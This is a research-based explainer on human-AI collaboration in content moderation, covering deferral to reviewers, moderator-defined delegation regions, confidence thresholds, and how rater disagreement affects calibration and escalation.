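GPT-5.4 returned only a verdict in these tests, so the ranking results come from the smaller evaluators. A random order gives an area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) of between 0.33 and 0.44, and the best of these evaluators reduced it to between 0.17 and 0.22. The next table shows the practical effect, using the best evaluator for each guard.

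| Error rate among accepted verdicts | Share of verdicts accepted |
|---|---|
| 10% | 24% to 36% |
| 15% | 38% to 52% |

Even allowing one in ten accepted verdicts to be wrong, about two thirds or more of the verdicts would need another check. Faulkner and colleagues suggest sending these to a stronger automated evaluator, since people aren't allowed to read the inputs. A platform that allows human review could send them to reviewers instead, but few could afford to review so many.

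A small network that used only a numerical summary of the text (an embedding) ranked errors almost as well as the fine-tuned models, and had the best AURC for Granite Guardian. It would cost much less to run on every message. Some privacy rules forbid using even the embedding, because software can partly reconstruct the text from it. Faulkner and colleagues therefore tried a coarser embedding with added noise. At a 10% error rate, the network then accepted 14% of gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts and less than 2% of the other two guards'.

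The evaluators' probabilities were too inaccurate to use directly. The lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of any evaluator on the held-out datasets was 0.206. An operator would need labeled examples from the service itself to set a threshold, but the privacy rules prevent anyone from collecting them. Users who agree to share their conversations could provide some, though their messages may differ from other users'.

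## Letting moderators define where the model may decide alone

Learning to defer needs a large set of past decisions to train on. Moderators who know their community can instead set the model's limits themselves. Before launch, they test the model on real posts and identify the kinds of content it handles reliably. The model then acts alone only on those. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) calls this approach conditional delegation and tests it on toxic comments.

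For example, a moderator might search for a particular insult and see that the model is nearly always right when it flags comments containing that word. The moderator then saves a rule to act on the model's flags for those comments. Flags on other comments can go to a reviewer or to a different model.

### How a region differs from a threshold

Moderators can define a region, the set of items on which the model may act alone, by the items' content instead of by a threshold on the model's confidence. This works even with models that return no usable confidence score, and it can block errors that the model makes with high confidence.

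The model in Lai and colleagues' study made many such errors. On Reddit comments, 54% of its flags were correct. Acting only on flags with a probability of at least 0.93 raised that to just 58%.

People can also read a region rule and argue about it before it takes effect, which is harder with a threshold of 0.93. But a region rule treats every flag inside the region alike, including the ones the model was unsure about.

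### An experiment with keyword rules

Lai and colleagues had earlier let a version of their model report toxic comments on a subreddit, one of Reddit's communities. The moderators asked them to shut it down because of the false alarms. (The paper gives no error rates for this trial.)

The experiment used a BERT-based classifier trained on about 70,000 Wikipedia comments. The researchers recruited 240 Mechanical Turk workers to act as moderators and excluded six who failed a simple test of judging toxicity. Half worked with 23,000 other Wikipedia comments, which resembled the training data, and half with 22,000 Reddit comments, which differed from it.

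Each participant could search for a word, read the comments that contained it and save the word as a rule. They had to save at least ten rules. They earned a bonus of 10 cents for every 100 toxic comments their rules reported and lost 10 cents for every 100 harmless ones. Nobody told them how accurate the model was.

The interface had four versions. One showed the model's decision on each comment. Another also highlighted the words behind each flag, and a third added a list of the 15 words that most often led the model to flag comments. The fourth had no model, so it reported every comment that contained a rule's keyword, much as Reddit's AutoModerator tool does.

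The table shows the precision of each participant's combined rules, averaged over participants, and net reports, which are toxic comments reported minus harmless comments reported. The net reports in the last row are estimates from the model's published precision, recall and accuracy.

| What participants had | Wikipedia: precision | Wikipedia: net reports | Reddit: precision | Reddit: net reports |
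|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's decisions | 94.2% | 860 | 67.6% | 1,514 |
| Decisions and highlighted words | 94.6% | 846 | 64.2% | 1,188 |
| Decisions, highlights and word list | 94.3% | 941 | 59.4% | 984 |
| Plain keyword rules, no model | 78.7% | 488 | 69.4% | 1,722 |
| Model alone, no rules | 89% | about 1,900 | 54% | about 600 |

In both settings, people with about ten minutes' experience wrote rules that made the model's flags more precise. On Wikipedia, the combination of rules and model beat plain keyword rules by about 15 percentage points. On Reddit it did not beat them, and the group with the word list did significantly worse. Single rules on Reddit had almost the same average precision in all four groups, at 61% to 63%.

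The gain on Wikipedia came with a large loss of coverage. The figures imply that a typical participant's rules kept about 970 of the roughly 2,400 flags the model would have raised without them. The rules avoided about 210 false alarms but lost more than 1,200 correct flags. If nobody reviews the other flags, the rules are worthwhile only if a false alarm does about six times as much harm as a correct flag does good.

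The trade is better if the remaining flags go to reviewers. By the same estimate, about 6% of the flags inside the rules were wrong, compared with about 15% of those outside. On Reddit, the rules written with only the model's decisions shown separated the errors more sharply, with about 32% wrong inside the rules and 60% outside. However, no platform would want to automate decisions when about a third of them are wrong.

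### Why the model didn't help on Reddit

Some insults are so rarely harmless on Reddit that a keyword rule alone is precise. Requiring the model to flag the comment too adds little precision and loses the toxic comments that the model misses. Two such words accounted for most of the net reports that a Reddit rule could achieve.

Seeing the model's decisions also seems to have led people to choose worse words for their rules. In all three Reddit groups that saw them, 55% to 59% of participants chose a common swear word, making it one of the ten most popular rules. It was not in the top ten for the group without a model. Redditors often use the word harmlessly, and the model wasn't good enough to distinguish those uses from harmful ones.

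Where the model worked well, it allowed rules that would be unworkable as plain keyword rules. The most productive rule on Wikipedia used the word "you". The model could usually tell a personal attack from an ordinary reply, whereas a plain keyword rule would have reported thousands of harmless comments.

### The effect of explanations

The highlighted words and the word list mainly saved time. Participants who had both along with the model's decisions wrote 1.5 rules a minute, compared with 1.2 for those who saw only the decisions. Neither aid significantly improved precision.

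Part of the saving came from participants copying words from the list. When the list was on screen, 35% of their rules were words from it, compared with 24% to 27% in the other groups. The list showed the words the model relied on most, and on Reddit many of these led to false alarms. Lai and colleagues suggest choosing words by how reliable the model is on them, or reminding people to look for its mistakes.

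Participants didn't seem to notice when their rules worked badly. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated their confidence that their rules improved the model at 3.7 on average, with no significant difference between Wikipedia and Reddit. Rules therefore need to be tested on labeled posts even when moderators are confident in them.

Real moderators might do better than these workers because they know their community's language and can test rules against past decisions. They would also have more than ten minutes, so their rules could cover more of the model's flags. The experiment didn't test this, or what happens when moderators update their rules over time.

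### Regions for a language model

The 2022 keyword classifier is far weaker than a current language model, so the precision figures don't apply to current models. But the method can limit where any model may decide alone, and for a language model those regions don't have to be keywords.

| Region | How the program recognizes it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword | Exact match | Misses misspellings and paraphrases |
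| Community or type of page | The platform's own records | Groups very different posts together |
| Language | A language detector | Posts that mix languages |
| Policy clause | A separate question to the model for each clause | More model calls, and clauses overlap |
| Topic | Another classifier | The classifier makes its own mistakes |

Moderators can define a region by policy clause, which suits them because they already think in terms of rules. An operator might let the model act alone on the rule against repeated advertising but not on the rule against harassment. The program should prompt the model about each clause separately. If it prompts only for whether a post breaks any rule and which one, the posts that the model passes aren't assigned to a clause, so the operator can't measure how often the model misses violations of each clause.

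*Altruism as Infrastructure* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, applied subreddits' own rules well in some communities and poorly in others, with no clear reason for the difference. Moderators who face that kind of pattern can't guess where the model is reliable, so they have to measure it.

Moderators also need to measure false alarms and misses separately. In *LLM-Mod* (2024), a language model judged 744 posts from nine subreddits. It passed 92.3% of the posts that broke no rule but was poor at catching those that did. Such a model can't safely clear posts from the review queue, because many of the posts it cleared would be violations.

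A separate program should enforce the region where the model may decide alone. Neumann and Turk (2026) point out in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that a written policy in a prompt can't fully control what a model does, so an operator can't rely on an instruction such as "decide only on advertising". Ordinary code that checks the community or the clause before acting doesn't have this problem.

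Software can also suggest regions. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) searched for groups of similar items on which people relied on an AI system too much or too little, and had a language model describe each group in words. They tested this on object detection and question answering, not on moderation. A platform could use a similar search to draft regions for its moderators to accept or reject.

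### How much testing a region needs

Small regions can look reliable by luck. When Lai and colleagues used the full set of labels to find the words on which their model was most precise, the top ten for Wikipedia included "July", "college" and "quality". The model probably flagged few comments containing these words. If it flagged five and was right each time, its precision would be 100%, but the earlier binomial bound would still allow an error rate of up to 45%.

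For a single region and a 5% limit, the bound requires 59 correct flags in a row. If moderators test ten candidate regions and want to be 95% sure that none of those they accept exceeds the limit, each region needs 104 correct flags in a row. Fifty regions defined by clause and language would need more labels each, so it is more practical to start with a few broad regions.

### Combining a region with a threshold

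An operator can require both that a post lies in an approved region and that the model is confident. Suppose that in a one-week trial, a model flags 1,000 posts, half as advertising and half as harassment, and reviewers check them all.

| Reason for flag | Confidence | Flags | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 0.90 or more | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| Advertising | Below 0.90 | 100 | 15 | 15% |
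| Harassment | 0.90 or more | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| Harassment | Below 0.90 | 200 | 90 | 45% |

The model is overconfident about harassment, so relying on a confidence threshold alone would let many of its mistakes through without review. The next table compares four policies. As in the earlier example, the costs are based on $0.50 per review, $2 per wrongful removal and reviewers who make no mistakes. The last column raises the cost of a wrongful removal to $5.

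| The model acts alone on | Automated | Wrong | Reviews | Cost at $2 | Cost at $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flags | 1,000 | 203 | 0 | $406 | $1,015 |
| Confidence of 0.90 or more | 700 | 98 | 300 | $346 | $640 |
| Advertising | 500 | 23 | 500 | $296 | $365 |
| Advertising with confidence of 0.90 or more | 400 | 8 | 600 | $316 | $340 |

The combined rule makes the fewest mistakes, but it isn't always the cheapest. Adding the threshold to the advertising rule sends 100 more posts to reviewers and prevents 15 wrongful removals. The extra reviews cost $50, so adding the threshold saves money only if each wrongful removal costs more than about $3.33.

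With a separate threshold for each region, the platform could automate some harassment flags too, if labeled examples show that the model is reliable on them at a confidence of, say, 0.999 or more.

### What moderators want to delegate

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have let moderators set such limits on a language model and then measured the errors. The closest is an interview study, *Creating Group Rules with AI* (Nayak, Shahid and colleagues, 2026). It asked 20 administrators of WhatsApp groups in India to draft group rules with Meta AI, which then ran on Llama 3.2, and to react to mock-ups of an assistant that would report violations and warn members.

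The limits these administrators wanted depended as much on relationships as on accuracy. Most were willing to let AI summarize violations and spot trends in large groups. In groups of friends or relatives, many wanted to speak to the offender themselves. A woman who runs a large group of computer science students, most of them men, would let AI warn members she doesn't know, because they might harass her if she warned them herself. Others liked the idea that an elderly relative could blame the AI for a correction instead of them.

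Some administrators wanted limits that change over time, such as withdrawing the AI's access to messages during an election. They also expected it to misread sarcasm and non-English messages. Nayak and colleagues didn't run the assistant on real group chats, so the study can't show whether those fears were justified or whether the administrators' limits would have prevented mistakes.

*Mind Your Ps and Qs* (2025) cites work showing that moderators prioritize keeping the final decision when they use automated tools. Under conditional delegation, they give up that decision for some posts but choose which ones.

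Wikipedia's Automoderator already combines a region with a threshold, although it doesn't use a general-purpose language model. It scores edits for the risk that other editors will undo them and reverts those above the threshold. According to the Wikimedia Foundation, which develops the tool, its models work only on article pages. Each language edition decides whether to turn the tool on and how to configure it.

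Wikimedia Foundation's *Announce multilingual revert risk model for Automoderator at wikis already using Automoderator* describes a plan to let administrators using a newer model set any threshold from 0.85 to 1. Staff offered an exact setting because the new model's performance varies more between languages than the old one's. They advised starting high, for example at 0.99, and lowering the threshold while checking for false alarms. Technical problems and a holiday freeze delayed the update from November 2025 to at least January 2026.

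Some Wikipedia editors have also switched automatic moderation off. The Ukrainian edition turned off Automoderator after reviewing its false alarms under the old model. On the Russian edition, a volunteer's bot called Reimu reverted 120,000 edits between 2017 and 2024, when its author disabled automatic reverts because he was dissatisfied with the false-alarm rate (The Signpost, 2024). He had already added a feature that posts suspicious edits to a chat channel, where people can decide what to do with them.

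## Content on which human raters disagree

A majority vote produces a reference label even when the raters are almost evenly divided. If three of five raters call a tweet offensive, the label is "offensive", and a model that leaves the tweet up is counted as wrong, even though the other two raters didn't consider the tweet offensive either.

One rater drawn at random from those five departs from the majority 40% of the time. The label itself is also shaky. Suppose exactly 60% of all possible raters would call the tweet offensive. A new panel of five would then reach the opposite verdict with probability

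Σₖ₌₀² C(5, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4⁵⁻ᵏ = 0.32

Almost a third of the time, having a second panel label the same tweet would change whether the same model's decision counted as correct.

### How much content is disputed

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known data on this question, the Multi-Domain Agreement tweets. Five American crowd workers judged each of 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the 2020 US election and Black Lives Matter. The researchers dropped workers who often mislabelled tweets on which three linguists had agreed. They picked many tweets on which a set of classifiers disagreed, and then estimated how often raters would disagree on the 400,000 tweets they had collected.

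In *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2025) later trained RoBERTa-Large, a small language model from 2019, on the majority labels. The last two columns compare its errors with those of one rater drawn from the five.

| Vote | Share of labeled tweets | Estimated share of all collected tweets | One rater departs from majority | RoBERTa-Large departs from majority |
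|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 42% | 69% | 0% | 5% |
| 4–1 | 29% | 19% | 20% | 18% |
| 3–2 | 28% | 12% | 40% | 39% |

As disagreement increases, the model's error rate rises almost exactly as fast as the raters' own. On tweets where the raters split 3–2, the model matched the majority about as often as an individual rater did. These tweets made up 28% of the test set but about 60% of the model's errors, so a confidence score that ranked errors perfectly would mostly pick out tweets on which people disagree.

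F1 scores also fall when raters disagree. RoBERTa-Large's F1 was 0.93 on unanimous tweets and 0.61 on 3–2 tweets. Leonardelli and colleagues' best BERT classifier fell from 0.86 to 0.57. They also relabeled part of the test set from OffensEval 2020, a competition in detecting offensive tweets, and rescored 81 of the competing systems. Their average F1 was 0.92 on unanimous tweets and 0.66 on 3–2 tweets. Only about 10% of the relabeled tweets were 3–2 splits, which helps explain why most entrants had scored above 0.90 overall.

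Raters disagree much more often about the tweets a platform might remove. In the estimate for all collected tweets, 39% of those with an "offensive" majority were 3–2 splits, compared with 9% of the others. The share of tweets counted as offensive therefore depends on how the splits are settled. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, suggest reporting a range by counting every ambiguous text first as a "no" and then as a "yes". If the 3–2 splits count as ambiguous, between 7% and 19% of the collected tweets were offensive, compared with 11% by majority vote.

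### Noise or values

One view is that disagreement is mostly noise. Raters get tired, misread a joke or lack the context, and a majority vote removes most of their mistakes. On this view, the reference label is the best available estimate of the right answer, and the minority votes can be discarded.

Some of the evidence from the tweets supports this. Leonardelli and colleagues read the tweets on which raters split 3–2 and found that many referred to an earlier tweet the raters couldn't see. They also found rhetorical questions and anger aimed at nobody in particular. The split tweets were also poor training data. A classifier trained on 900 unanimous tweets had an F1 of 0.746, which fell to 0.723 when 900 split tweets were added to the training data.

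The votes on split tweets weren't random, though. A classifier trained only on those tweets had an F1 of 0.639, which fell to 0.505 when the researchers replaced the labels with coin flips. But the same drop would also occur if raters were trying to find a right answer and often missing it.

The other view is that people disagree because they draw the line in different places. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, looked for evidence in HateXplain, a dataset in which three raters labeled each of 20,148 posts and highlighted the words that led to their decision. They took posts on which raters were divided between "hate speech" and "offensive", and measured the overlap between two raters' highlights as the number of words both had marked divided by the number either had marked. The average overlap was 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57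 for pairs who chose the same one. Some pairs highlighted identical words and still chose different labels. Careless misreading doesn't explain this well. However, three raters per post are too few to show whether the differences come from culture or from personal quirks.

*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) provides stronger evidence that disagreement partly reflects who the raters are. It trained a model to predict how offensive a particular rater would find a comment, on a scale from 0 to 4. The model's average error fell from 0.88 with only the text to 0.69 when it also had the rater's demographic details and answers to a survey about online experiences. This information shouldn't help so much if raters disagreed only because of inattention.

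Fleisig and colleagues also make a moral argument against majority voting. If a comment may demean a group, members of that group bear the harm and usually know the most about it, but they are often a small minority of the raters. One of them could be outvoted 4–1, and the raters would appear to be close to agreement.

Asking more people can't show whether disagreement comes from error or from real differences of opinion, because careless mistakes by 40% of raters and firm dissent by 40% both produce a 60–40 split. Asking the same people again would help, since careless votes would often change and firm ones would not. Raters can also say how sure they are, and *Disentangling Subjectivity and Uncertainty for Hate Speech Annotation and Modeling using Gaze* (Alacam, Hoeken et al., 2025) found that these confidence ratings help to separate real differences of opinion from uncertainty. A platform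 could collect them from its reviewers at almost no cost.

### Calibration to the majority or to the votes

When raters disagree about content, "80% confident" can mean either that there is an 80% chance the majority of a panel would agree with the decision, or that 80% of individual raters would.

Leonardelli and colleagues give the example "Set fire to Fox News (metaphorically)", which they reworded to protect its author. Three of five raters called it not offensive. Suppose 60% of all raters would agree, and a model decides not to flag it. The model's confidence should be 60% if it stands for the share of raters who agree with its decision, but if it stands for the chance of matching the reference label, the correct figure depends on how many people vote on that label.

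| Raters who set the reference label | Correct confidence in "do not flag" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 101 | 98% |

A model that is perfectly calibrated to the majority label can be 98% confident that most people would label a tweet inoffensive, even if 40% find it offensive. That confidence is the probability that a large panel's majority would choose that label, not the share of people who agree with it, so it is useless for finding disputed content.

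The choice also affects any correction fitted to labeled data. If the only label for this tweet is the majority's, the penalty that temperature scaling minimizes is 0.51 at 60% confidence and 0.02 at 98%, which pushes the fit toward higher confidence. If each of the five votes is a separate label, the average penalty is 0.67 at 60% and 1.58 at 98%, which pushes the fit toward 60%. An operator who has kept the individual votes can therefore calibrate confidence to vote share by fitting the temperature to those votes instead of the majority labels.

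On many platforms, one reviewer decides each case. The share of raters who would agree with a decision is then also the chance that the reviewer will agree, so the two kinds of calibration are the same. An operator who tests a model against five-person majorities but sends cases to single reviewers should expect those reviewers to overturn more of the model's decisions than the majorities did.

### Whether one model's confidence tracks disagreement

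A model trained only on majority labels could still be less confident on disputed items, since they tend to be harder. Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, found this pattern in text classifiers trained on three datasets, including the Multi-Domain Agreement tweets. The correlation between confidence and the share of raters who chose the majority label was between 0.37 and 0.45.

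However, an operator couldn't use their measure for routing. They defined confidence as the average probability that a classifier gave to the majority label during training. If a classifier is 97% sure of the minority's answer, its confidence is 3% by this definition, but a live system would output 97%. Some of the correlation must come from these confident errors.

RoBERTa-Large made errors of this kind. Rair and colleagues give three examples of tweets on which raters split 3–2 and the model was 96% to 97% confident. It contradicted the majority on two of them. These examples were selected, but the researchers also found a wider pattern when they grouped the 3–2 tweets by how similar they were in the model's internal representation. Fine-tuning had led the model to make almost uniform decisions within 98% of the groups, although only 32% had almost uniform majority labels.

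Larger language models have the same weakness. *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' accuracy and confidence on offensive language at different levels of rater agreement. The models, all from early 2025 or before, struggled with disputed items and were often overconfident about them. The researchers then added disputed items to the prompt as examples and to the fine-tuning data. Training on these items improved both accuracy and the match with human judgment, whereas adding tweets on which raters split 3–2 had made Leonardelli and colleagues' BERT classifier worse.

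Asking a model directly how raters would split doesn't solve the problem either. In *Bridging the Gap* (2025), language models predicted the majority label of the Multi-Domain Agreement tweets well but failed to reproduce the spread of votes, whether they predicted each rater's label or a probability. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreements?* reports that training models to reason by rewarding verifiably correct answers makes them worse at predicting disagreement, though it generally improves their performance. Most of the strongest current models reason before answering, so they may not be better at this than their predecessors.

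A model's confidence is related to how much human raters disagree, but an operator can't infer one from the other, because lower confidence doesn't always mean more disagreement. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez, 2025) compared rater disagreement, model confidence and other measures of difficulty for 29 models on three datasets. The measures were correlated, but the relationships were not linear and did not always run in the same direction.

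### Disagreement between models

Using several different models may be more informative than using one. Nakamura and colleagues had 13 models answer 14 yes-or-no questions, taken from published studies, about political texts such as speeches and news articles. The models ranged from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The three researchers also labeled the same 100 texts per question, without discussing the difficult ones.

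The study measured disagreement between models as the chance that two models picked at random (possibly the same one twice) give different answers, which is 2p(1 − p) when a share p of the models answer "yes". On the seven questions with better human agreement, this averaged 7.5% for texts on which the three people were unanimous and 25% for texts on which they split. On the other seven questions, the averages were 8.5% and 24%. The models also agreed with a person less often, on average, when the other two people disagreed with each other. Agreement was 66% rather than 89% on the seven questions with better human agreement, and 65% rather than 81% on the other seven.

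Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when a model and a person disagree, the text or rule is often ambiguous, so the disagreement shouldn't automatically count as the model's error. The texts aren't moderation cases, and the three researchers had no shared training, so professional moderators would probably agree with each other more often. Still, the study used much stronger models than most moderation tests do.

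Disagreement among models can predict disagreement among raters only if the models differ from one another. Leonardelli and colleagues used five versions of one BERT classifier, trained on slightly different mixes of the same data, and reported a correlation of 0.51 between the classifiers' votes and the raters'. That correlation uses a scale from "unanimously not offensive" to "unanimously offensive", so it mostly measures whether the classifiers and the raters chose the same label. Their published counts give a correlation of only about 0.16 between how divided the classifiers were and how divided the raters were, regardless of which label won.

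### Training a model to report the split

A more direct approach is to train the model on the raters' votes, as Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) did with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*. For each tweet, the model writes a label, a short explanation that includes reasons people might disagree, and a confidence between 0.5 and 1.

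Training has two stages. In the first, the model imitates reference answers, with more weight on the label when raters agreed and more on the explanation when they didn't. In the second, it writes several answers to each tweet and learns from rewards. One reward scores the explanation. The other, for a two-way decision, is

R = 1 − |p_model − p_raters|

where p_model is the probability of "offensive" implied by the model's label and confidence, and p_raters is the share of raters who chose "offensive". On a tweet that three of five raters called offensive, answering "offensive" at 60% earns the full reward of 1, and answering "offensive" at 98% earns 0.62. Answering "not offensive" at 55% earns 0.85, more than the correct label with too much confidence.

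The table gives results on the Multi-Domain Agreement tweets. The gap is the average difference between p_model and p_raters in percentage points.

| Training | Qwen3-8B: correct | Qwen3-8B: gap | Llama-3.1-8B: correct | Llama-3.1-8B: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 27 | 68.3% | 32 |
| Majority labels only | 81.7% | 20 | 81.8% | 24 |
| Labels, explanations and confidence | 80.4% | 17 | 80.9% | 19 |
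| Full two-stage method | 83.6% | 16 | 83.3% | 17 |

For comparison, a classifier with RoBERTa-Large's error rates that gave every tweet a confidence of 80% would have a gap of about 21 points. The models trained only on majority labels did about as well or worse, so an operator could learn little about the votes from their varying confidence. The full method is clearly better, but most of the improvement came from including explanations and confidence in ordinary fine-tuning, which is much simpler than the second stage.

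Lu and colleagues also report that the correlation between p_model and p_raters rose from 0.63 to 0.75 for Qwen when they replaced training on majority labels with the full method. Like the 0.51 above, this correlation can be high because the model chooses the right label on clear tweets, so it doesn't show how well confidence separates tweets with 3–2 splits from unanimous ones, the distinction that matters for a review queue.

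The skill transferred only partly to new tasks. Qwen trained on sarcasm and tested on the tweets had a gap of 23 points, compared with 27 for the untrained model, but its correlation was slightly lower (0.53 against 0.58). A platform would therefore probably need to collect several votes per item on its own content. The tweet training set alone contains about 33,000 votes.

Muhumuza and colleagues tested whether keeping the raters' votes also makes a model more accurate. They trained three versions of BERT on HateXplain. The first learned the majority label, the second learned the share of votes for each label, and the third had a separate output for each of 106 raters and averaged those outputs. Boundary posts are those that some raters labeled "hate speech" and all the others labeled "offensive."

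| Trained on | Correct, unanimous posts | Correct, disputed posts | Correct, boundary posts | Confidence when wrong on boundary posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80% | 58% | 60% | 71% |
| Vote shares | 80% | 58% | 61% | 65% |
| Each rater's labels | 83% | 55% | 55% | 50% |

Keeping the raters' votes lowered confidence on boundary errors but did not make the decisions more accurate. The third version's accuracy on disputed posts with the majority label "offensive" fell from 45% to 25%. No version could reliably predict a label that one vote would have changed.

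The lower confidence is useful only if confidence drops more on errors than on correct decisions. Averaging 106 outputs tends to lower confidence on both, and the comparison covers only errors, so it doesn't show whether the third version would be better at choosing which cases to send to reviewers.

Many boundary disputes, in which raters disagree over whether a post is hate speech or offensive, may not need a reviewer. They made up 43% of the disputed posts in the test set, and no rater had labeled any of them normal. A platform that removes both hate speech and offensive posts would remove these posts under either label, but if it removes only hate speech, the choice of label determines whether the post stays up.

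### Five prompted perspectives

Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, try to learn more from disagreement by examining the reasons as well as the verdicts. They give GPT-5.4-Nano, a small model, five prompts that each stress one consideration, namely protection from harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. The five "agents" judge a post separately, and each writes a justification and decides whether to keep or remove the post.

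A second program turns each justification into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then averages the similarity of the ten pairs. The justifications count as similar if the average is at least 0.72, a threshold chosen using 200 other posts. The verdicts count as agreeing if at least four of the five match. Together, these two tests give four patterns.

Wawer and Chudziak are most interested in posts for which the agents give similar reasons but reach different verdicts. They suggest that such posts involve a conflict of values, because the agents appear to interpret the text the same way but weigh it differently. If both the reasons and the verdicts differ, the text may be ambiguous or lack context. Posts with similar reasons and the same verdict should be the safest to moderate automatically.

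One study ran its test on 1,000 posts from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, an English dataset that keeps each rater's judgment. The study measured human disagreement as the spread of the ratings, scaled from 0 to 1.

| Justifications | Verdicts | Posts | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Agree | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Agree | 197 | 0.34 |
| Similar | Split | 127 | 0.81 |
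| Different | Split | 635 | 0.73 |

The next table compares the method with six others. The first figure is the correlation with human disagreement. The AUROC and F1 measure how well each method picks out the most disputed quarter of the posts. Sending every post to a person would give an F1 of 0.40.

| Signal | Correlation | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence, one agent | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
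| Sampling agreement, ten answers | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Entropy of the five verdicts | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Semantic entropy, ten answers | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Difference between justifications | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Four patterns | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Classifier trained on 200 labeled posts | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The patterns are clearly better than the usual confidence signals from a single agent, and they need half as many model calls as the two methods that sample ten answers. But they are only slightly better than measuring how different the justifications are. The 95% confidence interval for 0.41 is 0.36 to 0.46, which includes 0.38. Because both scores come from the same posts, a paired test could still find a real difference, but Wawer and Chudziak don't report such a test. The F1 advantage of 0.08 is more convincing because it was similar with Claude 4.5 Sonnet (0.07)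 and MiniMax M3 (0.09).

The different prompts seem to matter. With five copies of the same prompt, F1 fell to 0.50, no better than the simple difference between justifications. Three perspectives gave 0.55 and seven gave 0.60.

The results support the scores better than they support the theory behind the four patterns. People disagreed much more about the 41 posts with the same verdict and similar reasons than about the 197 posts with the same verdict and different reasons. The first group is small, but the gap of 0.25 is large. Under the theory, that group should have been the safest to automate, so an operator who followed it would automate the wrong group first.

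Average human disagreement was 0.38 when at least four agents agreed on the verdict and 0.74 when they didn't. This division accounts for about nine tenths of the variation between the four group averages, so the justifications explain little of it.

The published averages are also hard to reconcile with the positive correlation of 0.38 between human disagreement and the difference between justifications. Average human disagreement was higher for the 168 posts with similar justifications (0.76) than for the 832 with different ones (0.64). Both results can be true only if the relationship is strongly positive within the larger group, which the paper doesn't show. The paper also doesn't explain how it turns four categories into the single score it correlates with human disagreement.

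Routing by these patterns would be difficult. The agents split on 762 of the 1,000 posts, far too many to send to people. Escalating only the 127 posts with similar reasons but different verdicts would be manageable, but the most disputed quarter contains about 250 posts, so about half or more of those disputed posts would never reach a reviewer. The agents would probably split less often on a platform's ordinary posts, since this sample contains many disputed ones.

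A small network gives similar results with much less computation, because it doesn't need a language model to write five justifications. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) trained the network on about 3,000 posts from the same corpus, each rated by roughly 11 people. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.42 to 0.45 with actual disagreement, depending on the training method, compared with 0.44 for the four patterns. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different posts and measures. The network also needs human ratings, and it underestimated disagreement on the most polarized posts, where about half the raters chose each end of the scale.

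One of Wawer and Chudziak's examples shows why the reasons are hard to interpret. A post's author writes that "these people" have lost touch with reality and are destroying what "we" built. The agents concerned with harm and community norms would remove the post, while those concerned with free expression and the law would keep it. The disagreement might disappear if the agents were told who "these people" are, even though it looks like a conflict of values. Wawer and Chudziak accept that their method can't distinguish a conflict of values from missing context, and that a written justification may not reflect how the model reached its verdict.

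### What escalation achieves

Identifying a disputed post is useful only if human review can improve on the model's decision, and review by one person may not. On tweets that split raters 3–2, a single rater matched the majority 60% of the time and RoBERTa-Large did so 61.5% of the time, so paying for a single rater's opinion would not have brought the decisions closer to the reference labels.

The earlier cost rule leads to the same conclusion. If a review costs a tenth as much as an error and individual reviewers disagree with the majority on 40% of such items, review is worthwhile only when the model's decision is more than 50% likely to be wrong. A model that picks the more likely answer never exceeds that threshold. For a platform that wants to match the majority view, single reviewers are more useful on posts that people would agree about but the model gets wrong.

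Other comparisons also suggest that one untrained person is a weak check. In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024), GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both older small models, did better than individual raters on three of five datasets of offensive or similar language. Nakamura and colleagues found that 165 crowd workers agreed with the three researchers less than recent models did. Professional moderators know the policy and can often see the thread and the author's history, so they should do better than these workers, especially on posts disputed only because context is missing.

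A panel gives a more stable answer than a single reviewer, but adding reviewers improves stability slowly. On a post that splits people 60–40, a panel of five finds the majority view 68% of the time, compared with 60% for one person, and costs five times as much. The main advantage of a panel is that it shows how divided reviewers are, so a platform can respond to a 3–2 vote more mildly than to a 5–0 vote, for example with a warning label or reduced distribution.

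The choice of reviewers matters more if the disagreement reflects values. Fleisig and colleagues' model predicts which group a comment targets and how members of that group would rate it. A platform could use such predictions to send a comment to reviewers from the targeted group when that group is likely to disagree with the majority. This would burden those reviewers with reading abuse aimed at people like themselves. Muhumuza and colleagues say the reviewers should at least have volunteered for the work and should receive fair pay, warnings about the content and mental-health support.

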